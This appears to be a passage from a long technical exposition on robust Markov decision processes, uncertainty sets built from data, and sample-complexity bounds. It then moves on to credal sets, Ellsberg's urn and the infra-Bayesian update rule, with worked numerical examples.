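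If the adversary can choose $p$ again in every round, the planner can still guarantee an average as close to one half as it likes, but tossing a single coin no longer works, because the adversary can set $p=1$ in the first round, in case the planner stops, and $p=0$ afterwards. No Markov policy guarantees more than 0, and no policy with finite memory comes close to one half. The planner has to keep adjusting to the adversary's past choices. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite stochastic game has a long-run average value if both players may use the whole history. Grand-Clément points out that this result doesn't transfer directly to robust MDPs, where the adversary cannot react to the past.

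Grand-Clément and Vieille ask how simple a good policy can be if the adversary's choice is fixed. They give the adversary in the Big Match a third option, under which the round pays one half and an attempt to stop has no effect. The adversary may use the three options with any fixed probabilities. The planner can toss a coin in every round, try to stop as long as it lands heads, and continue forever after the first tails. This again guarantees one half, and the planner has to remember only whether tails has come up. Markov policies cannot get close to this guarantee because they randomise independently in each round, which gives the number of attempts the wrong distribution. In some other games, the planner must also keep track of what the adversary did.

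In all these examples some moves are irreversible. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) notes that both players in a stochastic game have optimal stationary strategies whenever the average-reward Bellman equation has a solution, and proves a similar result for robust MDPs. At the junction, the planner always comes back, so a mistake does not lower the long-run average reward. If $p$ is fixed at 0 or 1, the adapting policy averages one half per step, as much as a planner who knew $p$ from the start, while the best stationary policy guarantees only a quarter. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty set may link transition probabilities in different states, and the planner can use the whole history.

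## Building an uncertainty set from data

The last three sections took the uncertainty set as given. In practice, a planner usually starts from an estimate $\bar P$ of the kernel and lets the adversary choose anything close to it. For each state-action pair, the permitted distributions form a ball

$$\mathcal P_{sa}=\big\{p:\ D(p,\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\sigma\big\},$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the radius. The adversary chooses from each ball separately, so the whole set is sa-rectangular. Early models instead put linear limits on the transition probabilities, which, according to Ou and Bi, could represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to overcautious policies.

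A planner may want a positive radius because the estimate comes from limited data, in which case the radius should shrink as more data arrive. A planner may also want one because the policy may have to run in an environment that differs from the one that produced the data. More data from the original environment does not justify shrinking the part of the radius that allows for this difference.

### The adversary's problem inside a ball

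Robust value iteration has to find the lowest average of the next value $v$ over the distributions in each ball. Suppose a machine will next be broken, worn or in good order, with values 2, 5 and 10. In ten trials of an action, it ended up broken three times, worn twice and in good order five times, the same counts as in an example from Russel and Petrik's *Beyond Confidence Regions*. The estimated distribution is therefore $\bar p=(0.3,0.2,0.5)$, which gives an average next value of 6.6.

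The $L_1$ distance is $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\bar p(s')|$, and total variation is half of that. Moving probability $x$ from one state to another changes two entries by $x$, so an $L_1$ radius of 0.4 lets the adversary move 0.2. Each unit moved to the worst state lowers the average by the difference between the two states' values, so the adversary takes probability from the best state first. With a radius of 0.4, it moves 0.2 from "good order" to "broken", which gives $(0.5,0.2,0.3)$ and an average of 5.0. With a radius of 1.2, it can move 0.6, so it takes all 0.5 from "good order" and 0.1 from "worn", and the average falls to 2.3.

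The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}$. For this distance the adversary's problem reduces to a search over one number $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\bar p)\le\sigma}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

To see why, let $Z$ be the sum inside the logarithm and let $p_\lambda(s')=\bar p(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}/Z$. Writing out the definitions gives, for every $p$ and every $\lambda>0$,

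$$\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=-\lambda\ln Z+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The middle term is never negative, and the last term is at least $-\lambda\sigma$ inside the ball, so the right-hand side of the dual formula is always a lower bound. The bound is exact if $p=p_\lambda$ and $p_\lambda$ lies on the edge of the ball. The worst distribution therefore multiplies each estimated probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the value of the state. With $\sigma=0.1$, the best $\lambda$ is about 7.9, and the average is again 5.0.

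The chi-squared divergence is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\bar p(s'))^2/\bar p(s')$. If the radius $\sigma$ is small enough, the lowest average of $v$ is its estimated mean minus $\sqrt\sigma$ times its standard deviation. For larger radii, *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a dual formula that caps the values at a level $\alpha$ and searches for the best $\alpha$.

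Unlike these distances, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar two states are, because it weights the probability moved by how far it moves. Suppose the three conditions lie in a row, one unit apart. Moving probability from "good order" to "worn" lowers the value by 5 per unit of distance, while moving it to "broken" lowers the value by 4 per unit, so the adversary chooses the shorter move.

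| Distance | Radius | Worst distribution (broken, worn, good order) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 5.0 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.49, 0.22, 0.29 | 5.0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.47, 0.24, 0.29 | 5.0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 5.6 |

Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball gives zero probability to any next state whose estimated probability is zero. Total variation and Wasserstein balls can include distributions that give such a state positive probability, which matters if the data contain no example of a rare accident.

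### When the robust value is a valid lower bound

A policy earns at least its worst-case value whenever the true kernel is in the uncertainty set, because the worst case is a minimum over that set. So if a set built from data contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's true value with at least that probability. The bound holds for all policies at once, including one the planner picks using the same data. This protects against what Ou and Bi call the optimizer's curse, in which a planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated.

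For $L_1$ balls, we can derive a sufficient radius $\psi$ from Hoeffding's inequality. The $L_1$ distance between $p$ and $\bar p$ is twice the largest value of $\bar p(B)-p(B)$ over all groups $B$ of next states. After $n$ independent observations, the chance that $\bar p(B)$ exceeds the true probability by $\psi/2$ or more is at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$ for any one group. There are $2^S$ groups and $SA$ state-action pairs, so the total chance of failure is at most $\delta$ if

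$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac2n\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

Quadrupling the amount of data therefore halves the radius. The next table applies this formula to the machine, with one action in each of the three states and $\delta=0.1$, assuming the observed frequencies stay the same.

| Observations per pair | $L_1$ radius | Worst-case average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
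| 1,000 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 6.5 |

The factor $2^S$ makes the radius grow like the square root of the number of states. With 100 states, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 observations of each state-action pair, the radius is still 0.40. Russel and Petrik show that under restrictive conditions $S$ can replace $2^S$, which would lower it to 0.16.

### Why the bound is often much too low

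A product of balls lets every estimate be wrong in the harmful direction at once. Suppose a courier goes to one of 100 districts at random and has a separate, unknown probability of delivering on time in each. In each district, 50 of 100 past deliveries were on time. The standard error is 0.05 for one district but only 0.005 for the average over all of them, because independent errors mostly cancel. A 95% lower bound on the courier's overall success rate is therefore about 0.49. But covering all 100 probabilities at once with 95% confidence requires intervals that reach down to about 0.34, and the adversary then sets every probability to 0.34.

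Even a single ball can be wider than necessary, because it surrounds the estimate in every direction, whereas the return depends only on the average of one value function. Russel and Petrik point out that in a Bayesian analysis, a set can give a return estimate that is safe with 95% probability even if it contains the true kernel with lower probability. If the planner knows the value function $v$, the bound is safe as long as each ball includes one distribution whose average of $v$ is as low as a suitable quantile of the posterior.

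For the machine with ten observations and a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true average is above 4.5 is more than $1-0.1/3$, where $0.1/3$ is the share of $\delta$ assigned to one of the three pairs. The $L_1$ ball gave a lower bound of 2.5.

The planner doesn't know the value function in advance, because it depends on the uncertainty set. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF, starts with one candidate value function and builds the smallest balls that are safe for it. It then solves the robust MDP. If the balls are not safe for the resulting value function, the algorithm adds that function to the candidates and tries again. It may never finish, so after 100 rounds their implementation uses ordinary Bayesian credible regions instead, which are balls that contain most of the posterior probability.

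On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, RSVF's return estimates were considerably closer to the true optimum than those from credible regions or the Hoeffding radius. The target allowed the robust methods to overestimate the return 5% of the time, but none ever did, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary there. RSVF also needs a prior, and its argument does not extend to frequentist guarantees.

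Another approach is the distributionally robust MDP, in which the adversary picks a distribution over kernels. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, represent what the planner knows as nested sets, each with a confidence level. The conservation group, for example, might be certain that an unprotected tiger population faces an extinction risk between 0.08 and 0.2, and at least 90% sure that the risk is no more than 0.14. The worst distribution puts probability 0.9 on 0.14 and 0.1 on 0.2, for an average of 0.146. If the risk varies independently from year to year, doing nothing is then worth 4.32, which is now more than the 4.22 from protecting the tigers. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) uses a Wasserstein ball of distributions over kernels instead of nested sets.

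Lin and Zhou (2025) object in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* that this approach can still be too cautious, and that the adversary's distribution does not change with data that arrive while the policy is running. In their model, the planner updates a posterior over the unknown parameters at every step and applies a risk measure to it, such as the average outcome in the worst 10% of cases. The planner therefore becomes less cautious as the posterior narrows. However, the posterior becomes part of the state, so the planner must solve a problem with infinitely many states.

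### How much data robust learning needs

Most research on learning in robust MDPs addresses changes in the environment rather than errors in the estimate. Researchers in this area also use "distributionally robust" for a plain ball around a kernel. The ball is usually centred on a true but unknown nominal kernel $P^0$. The learner has a simulator that produces $N$ independent next states from $P^0$ for every state-action pair. It estimates the kernel from the observed frequencies, draws a ball of the given radius $\sigma$ around the estimate, and runs robust value iteration. Researchers then ask how large the total number of samples, $NSA$, must be for the resulting policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value over the ball around $P^0$.

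All the data therefore come from the centre of the ball, and the adversary acts only once the policy is in use. The learner never sees a deviation, so it cannot learn how large the radius should be from any amount of this data.

Without an adversary ($\sigma=0$), the learner needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms, as in all the rates below. One might expect robustness to raise this number. Shi and colleagues proved that with total variation it never does. The requirement is

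$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

and no method can do better. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, this is a twentieth of what ordinary learning needs.

The reason is that the adversary evens out the values of different states. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values. From any state, the adversary can move a fraction $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, so $M\le1+\gamma[(1-\sigma)M+\sigma m]$. Since rewards are nonnegative, $m\ge\gamma m$. Subtracting gives

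$$M-m\le\frac1{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the values differ by at most 3.6, compared with up to 10 in an ordinary MDP, so an error in the estimated kernel matters less.

With the chi-squared divergence, robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning. Suppose an accident has a nominal probability of 0.01. In a total variation ball of radius 0.2 the adversary can raise this to 0.21, and an estimation error of 0.001 changes the result by 0.001. In a chi-squared ball of radius 1 the adversary can raise it to

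$$0.01+\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.11,$$

and the same error changes this by about 0.006, because the square root is steep near zero. The learner has to estimate rare events more accurately. For a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues proved that it needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, and that this is optimal.

The KL divergence has the same difficulty, and the answer also depends on $p_\wedge$, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. In November 2026, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, gave the tightest bounds so far. If $\sigma$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_\wedge$, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. For $\sigma$ between $1-\gamma$ and $\ln(1/p_\wedge)$, it needs at least

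$$\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{\sigma e^\sigma}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)}{p_\wedge}\Big\}$$

times as much. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma=1$ and $p_\wedge=0.001$, the lower bound is 100 times the ordinary requirement, and the upper bound is about 1,000 times.

Once $\sigma$ reaches $\ln(1/p_\wedge)$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, and this takes about $SA/p_\wedge$ samples for any accuracy $\varepsilon$. Learning becomes easier only because the policy now assumes that the worst possible next state will always occur.

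Here is how the requirements compare with ordinary learning for discounted rewards. Wang and colleagues report the chi-squared bounds, which match only within a certain range of radii.

| Distance | Samples relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | $\min\{1,(1-\gamma)/\sigma\}$ |
| Chi-squared | between $1+\dfrac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}$ and $1+\dfrac{\max\{\sigma,\sqrt\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}$ |
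| KL, $\sigma$ from 1 to $\ln(1/p_\wedge)$ | at least the maximum above, at most $\dfrac1{p_\wedge}+\dfrac{e^\sigma}{1-\gamma}$ |

The advantage of total variation does not always survive a change of objective. For long-run average reward, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, found matching upper and lower bounds in August 2026. Their result uses the bias span, which measures how much the starting state affects the total reward. Let $H_0$ be the span for the nominal kernel and $H_\sigma$ the span for the robust problem. Ordinary learning needs about $SAH_0/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Robust learning to an accuracy finer than about $\sigma H_0$ needs

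$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2\big).$$

If both spans are 20 and $\sigma=0.1$, that is three times as much data as ordinary learning needs. The uncertainty sets account for part of the difference from the discounted case. Shi and colleagues give every pair the same radius, which keeps the spread of values below about $1/\sigma$. Yang and colleagues allow smaller radii for some pairs, so the spread can be larger.

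### Learning without a simulator

With a simulator, the learner can sample transitions from any state. A learner that has to act in the training environment sees only the states it can reach there, which may not include those that matter at deployment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this the curse of support shift. Suppose a robot never falls over in training, but at deployment the adversary can make it fall with probability $\sigma$, and only one of two actions gets it up again. The robot can't learn which action works, however long it trains.

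In this setting, regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the learner's current policy. The rewards the learner collects during training don't count. Lu and colleagues show that for total variation balls, every algorithm has regret of order $\sigma HK$ on some problem with $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, so its average regret per episode doesn't shrink as $K$ grows.

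They also identify a case that avoids the problem, in which the optimal robust value is zero in some state. This is true if, say, a crash ends all rewards. The worst the adversary can do is then to cause a crash, after which no decision matters, so the learner loses nothing by never having practised there. Their algorithm needs about

$$\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, which is again no more than ordinary online learning needs.

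*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of the general case by a ratio $C$. This is the largest value, over all policies and states, of the probability of visiting the state under the policy's worst kernel divided by the probability under the nominal kernel. If a state comes up in one of 10,000 training episodes but in one of ten episodes under the worst kernel, $C$ is at least 1,000.

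Their algorithm, ORBIT, estimates each action's robust value, which is pessimistic about deployment, and adds an optimistic bonus to encourage exploration. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{CK}$ for total variation, chi-squared and KL balls, which is the optimal dependence on both $C$ and $K$. But $C$ can be exponentially large. He et al. construct problems with $A$ actions where $C = 2^{2A}$ and every algorithm has regret of order $2^A\sqrt K$.

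ORBIT still trains only on the nominal kernel. If an adversary is already choosing kernels from the uncertainty set while the learner collects data, the observed frequencies may not converge to the centre of a ball, so the learner needs a different theory of learning.

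## Credal sets over environments in infra-Bayesianism

The uncertainty sets in the previous sections contain transition kernels. To use such a set, a planner has to know what the states are and assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses sets of environments, which may depend on the whole past. Its decision rule comes from an older literature on imprecise probability.

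### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set $C$ is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. The worst-case expectation of a reward $f$ over $C$ is

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_C[f]=\min_{p\in C}\sum_x p(x)\,f(x),$$

and the maximin rule chooses the option for which this number is highest. If $C$ contains only one distribution, the rule maximises expected reward in the ordinary way.

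Convexity means $C$ contains every average of its members. For example, the coins that land heads with probability between 0 and 1/4 form a credal set. If we add the coins with probability between 3/4 and 1, the set is no longer convex, because it contains the coins with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 but not their average, the fair coin. Filling the gap doesn't change any worst-case expectation, just as filling such gaps didn't change the robust Bellman operator.

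In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability $y$ of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of black is $2/3-y$. These distributions form a credal set. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. A bet on red guarantees an expected reward of 1/3, while a bet on black guarantees 0, so the maximin rule chooses red. If the choice is instead between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, the rule chooses black-or-yellow, which has an expected reward of 2/3 for every $y$, while red-or-yellow guarantees only 1/3.

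*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes these as people's typical choices. No single distribution explains both. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the opposite, because yellow wins in both of the larger bets. In infra-Bayesian writing, "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, means that an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

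In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of credal sets to two books. Isaac Levi's 1980 book helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent beliefs. Peter Walley's 1991 book gave a standard theory of "lower previsions", which are worst-case expectations read as the highest price someone would pay for a gamble.

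### The axiom that changes

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, whatever $h$ is. The urn choices violate this axiom. Let $f$ be the bet on red, $g$ the bet on black and $h$ the bet on yellow. The maximin rule prefers $f$ to $g$. But an equal mixture of $f$ and $h$ guarantees only 1/6, while an equal mixture of $g$ and $h$ guarantees 1/3, so the rule prefers the mixture containing $g$.

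Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, therefore require independence only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it is equally good in every state of the world. They call this certainty-independence:

$$f\succ g\iff \alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\succ\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h\quad\text{for every constant } h \text{ and } 0<\alpha<1.$$

Unlike a constant, the bet on yellow adds different amounts to the two sides, because it hedges the bet on black. The fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be.

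Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either one. They prove that these two axioms, together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and monotonicity, hold exactly when someone ranks options by their worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. The theorem doesn't cover where the set comes from or whether it contains the true distribution.

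### Is the rule too cautious?

A common objection to maximin is that the worst case can be absurd. If the credal set includes an environment where a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this particular problem by combining worst cases with ordinary probabilities. As Vanessa Kosoy explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, the agent has a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a set of distributions. If $\zeta_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$ and $C_i(\pi)$ is its credal set when the agent follows policy $\pi$, the agent maximises

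$$\sum_i\zeta_i\min_{p\in C_i(\pi)}\mathbb E_p[R].$$

Suppose an agent gives weight 0.95 to a hypothesis under which two policies guarantee rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, and weight 0.05 to a second hypothesis under which the reward can be zero whatever the agent does. The policies are worth 0.38 and 0.57. The second hypothesis adds nothing to either value, so the agent acts as if it had never considered that hypothesis. If the agent had put the possibilities from both hypotheses into one credal set, both policies would be worth 0.

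This reply works only if the agent can assign a probability to the bad possibility. Within a single hypothesis, the rule is as cautious as it was for the conservation group, whose decision depended entirely on the highest extinction risk it allowed for. The agent's caution therefore depends on which possibilities it assigns probabilities to and which it leaves open.

### When no hypothesis is true

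Infra-Bayesianism began with the problem of non-realisability, in which a Bayesian learner gives no weight to the true environment. Such a learner lacks the usual guarantee that its predictions eventually become about as good as if it had known the true environment from the start.

Kosoy argues that no agent in the real world can have the true environment among its hypotheses. An agent has to compute what its hypotheses predict, so it is more complex than any of them. A world that contains the agent, or other agents just as complex, is therefore too complex to be one of those hypotheses.

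For any method of predicting bits, we can construct a sequence that it fails to predict. The next bit is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the method never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Anyone who can run the method can generate the sequence, but the method can't include the sequence among its own hypotheses, because it would have to predict its own predictions and then contradict them.

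An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only some features of the world and allows every environment that has them. Kosoy's example is a hypothesis about every second bit of a sequence, with no restriction on the others, which may even be uncomputable. A Bayesian prior cannot leave those bits unrestricted, however broad it is, because averaging any collection of distributions gives a single distribution, which assigns a probability to every bit.

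### Environments and crisp causal laws

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses "history" for a finite sequence of action-observation pairs and "destiny" for an infinite one. An environment $\mu$ assigns probability $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ to each next observation $o$, given a history $h$ and action $a$. A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(h)$ to every history $h$.

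Together they determine a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over destinies. A history that agrees with the policy has the probability

$$\mu^\pi(a_1o_1\dots a_no_n)=\prod_{t=1}^n\mu(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history before step $t$. Any other history has probability zero. The reward $R$ is a function of the whole destiny, such as a discounted sum.

Now take a set $\mathcal E$ of environments. Its crisp causal law is the function

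$$\Lambda_{\mathcal E}(\pi)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal E\},$$

which gives a credal set over destinies for each policy. An agent with this one hypothesis chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expectation of $R$ over $\Lambda_{\mathcal E}(\pi)$. "Crisp" means that the law uses credal sets, rather than the more general objects that updating requires.

For example, suppose an agent sees one bit per step. Before each bit, it can guess, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, or pass and earn 0.4. Its hypothesis is that every even bit is a fair coin flip regardless of the past, and that the odd bits are unconstrained, so they may depend on the past and even on the current guess. The set $\mathcal E$ contains every environment with fair even bits, and $\Lambda_{\mathcal E}(\pi)$ contains every distribution in which the actions follow $\pi$ and each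 even bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability given everything before it.

The agent can find its best policy without listing these environments. A guess on an even bit is worth 0.5, so guessing beats passing. On an odd bit, passing is better because it guarantees 0.4, while a guess guarantees nothing. The best policy therefore guesses on even bits and passes on odd ones, for an average of 0.45 per step.

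A Bayesian agent that believes its guesses don't affect the bits never passes, because it always gives at least one of the two values a probability of one half or more. If a computer simulates this agent and sets each odd bit to the opposite of its guess, the agent earns 0 on every odd step and an average of 0.25 over all steps. The infra-Bayesian agent would still average 0.45.

If the odd bits are all 0, a Bayesian agent that has this pattern among its hypotheses soon earns 0.75 per step, while the infra-Bayesian agent continues to pass. To do better, the infra-Bayesian agent needs a second, more specific hypothesis about the odd bits and a way to learn that this hypothesis holds. Regret bounds address this learning problem.

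### Two details of the definition

In the junction example from the section on fixed and changing kernels, taking the convex hull of the two cases $p=0$ and $p=1$ reduced the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37. The convex hull in a causal law does not reduce the guarantee, because averaging two distributions over destinies corresponds to tossing a coin once, before the first step, to choose the environment. The environment then stays the same, so the agent can still find out which one it is in.

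The restriction to deterministic policies matters more. To randomise, an agent has to treat a coin toss as an observation, and its hypothesis has to include the assumption that the coin is fair and unpredictable. At the junction, a planner without such a coin can guarantee only 3.84, because its first action fails under one of the two values of $p$.

Deterministic policies are also the reason the hypothesis is the law and not the set of environments. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, both numbered 0 and 1. The outcome is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in another. We can add a third in which the outcome equals the action. If the agent takes action 0, the third environment behaves like the first, and if it takes action 1, like the second. Adding the third environment therefore changes the set but not the law, and no deterministic policy can distinguish the new set from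 the old one.

### How conditioning reverses a plan

In a variant of the urn example, somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives a reward $g$ and has nothing to decide. If it isn't, the agent can bet on red or black. With $g=1$, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black-or-yellow, so the best plan is black. With $g=0$, the best plan is red.

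The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red is

$$\frac{1/3}{1-y},$$

which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black ranges from 2/3 down to 0. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent bets on red, whatever $g$ was.

With $g=1$ this reverses the plan. The worst case for black is $y=2/3$, when there are no black balls. Before the draw this case was harmless, because the ball would probably have been yellow and the agent would have been paid. Conditioning discards that payment. An agent that updates this way ends up with the bet on red-or-yellow, so its guarantee before the draw is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The street seller who recalculated the worst case after arriving in the second town had the same problem, which a rectangular set would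 have prevented.

Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't solve this. It keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, which here means $y=0$. Black then has probability 2/3, so the agent bets on black in both cases and reverses its plan for $g=0$. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that every earlier rule for updating sets of priors reversed at least one of the two plans.

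### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Alex Appel keep the information that conditioning discards. They replace each distribution with a pair $(m,b)$, which they call an affine measure or a-measure. The measure $m$ assigns outcomes nonnegative weights that need not add up to 1, and $b$ is a nonnegative constant. Under each pair, the value of a reward $f$ is $\sum_x m(x)f(x)+b$, and the agent takes the lowest value over all pairs in its set. At the start, each distribution $p$ in a credal set becomes the pair $(p,0)$.

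When the agent learns that the outcome is in a set $L$, each pair changes as follows:

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \Big(m\text{ restricted to }L,\ \ b+\sum_{x\notin L}m(x)\,g(x)\Big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the reward the agent would have received from an outcome that the observation rules out. The weights on $L$ stay as they are, without division by their sum. A distribution that made the observation unlikely therefore keeps only a small total weight.

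For the urn, the update gives red a weight of 1/3 and black a weight of $2/3-y$, and adds the constant $yg$. If $g=1$, a bet on black is worth $(2/3-y)+y=2/3$ for every $y$. A bet on red is worth $1/3+y$, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black.

| Reward if yellow | Bet if not yellow | Guarantee before the draw | After conditioning | After the infra-Bayesian update |
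|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first and last columns of guarantees agree for any set and any observation, because the update moves the part of the sum that comes from ruled-out outcomes into the constant. This leaves the total for each pair unchanged, so the minimum is unchanged too.

A final step rescales the set so that a reward of 0 on every remaining outcome has value 0 and a reward of 1 has value 1. Rescaling subtracts the same amount from every option's value and multiplies the results by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. It fails only if these two rewards have the same value, in which case nothing the agent does can improve its worst case. If the original set contains a single distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

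### Why a credal set is not enough

To see whether any credal set over red and black leads to the same choices as the updated pairs, suppose a yellow ball pays 1/2, and compare two choices the agent might face if the ball isn't yellow.

| Reward if red | Reward if black | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

After the update, the agent prefers the second row to the first, but the third to the fourth. The third and fourth rows are the first and second with 1/2 added to both rewards. Adding 1/2 to every reward raises the worst-case expectation over any credal set by exactly 1/2, so it can't reverse a preference. The agent's choices therefore violate certainty-independence, which every worst-case expectation over a credal set satisfies.

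A set of affine measures can represent these choices because it does not have to satisfy that axiom. Kosoy calls the general objects infradistributions and prefers to describe them as rules that assign a value to every reward function. An ordinary probability distribution gives a linear rule, while an infradistribution only has to give higher values to higher rewards and be concave, meaning that the value of an average of two reward functions is at least the average of their values.

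Hanany and Klibanoff keep plans consistent using credal sets alone, by conditioning only some of the distributions. Their urn swaps the roles of red and black, so one third of the balls are black, and the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Conditioning every distribution on the ball not being yellow therefore gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow pays nothing, their rule keeps the distributions that give black a conditional probability of at least 1/2. If yellow pays 1, it keeps those that give black at most 1/2. If the agent can also take a sure 19/36 whenever the ball isn't yellow, these limits become at least 19/36 and at most 17/36, so no distribution is kept in both cases.

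Their updated set can therefore depend on the plan and on the options that were available when the agent made it. The infra-Bayesian update needs only the reward on the outcomes that the observation rules out. It then works for any choice among the remaining outcomes, but it requires a more complicated object.

The constants can also make maximin agree with the rule of choosing the smallest maximum shortfall. Without them, the conservation group would protect the tigers under maximin but do nothing under the shortfall rule. The best achievable value is 1.59 lower at an extinction risk of 0.2 than at 0.08, so we add a constant of 1.59 at the higher risk. This raises the worst case for doing nothing from 3.57 to 5.16, while the worst case for protection stays at 4.22, so maximin now also favors doing nothing.

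### What consistency costs

The updated agent bets on black partly because of what a yellow ball would have paid, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. This violates consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a choice. According to Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, anyone averse to unknown odds generally has to give up either this principle or consistency with earlier plans. They had people make choices before and after a signal about an urn like Ellsberg's. Most who were neutral towards unknown odds satisfied both principles, while most who were averse violated at least one.

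Infra-Bayesians choose consistency because their guarantees apply to the whole policy, judged before the first step. An agent could also preserve these guarantees by choosing its policy at the start and never updating, but it would have to plan for every possible history in advance.

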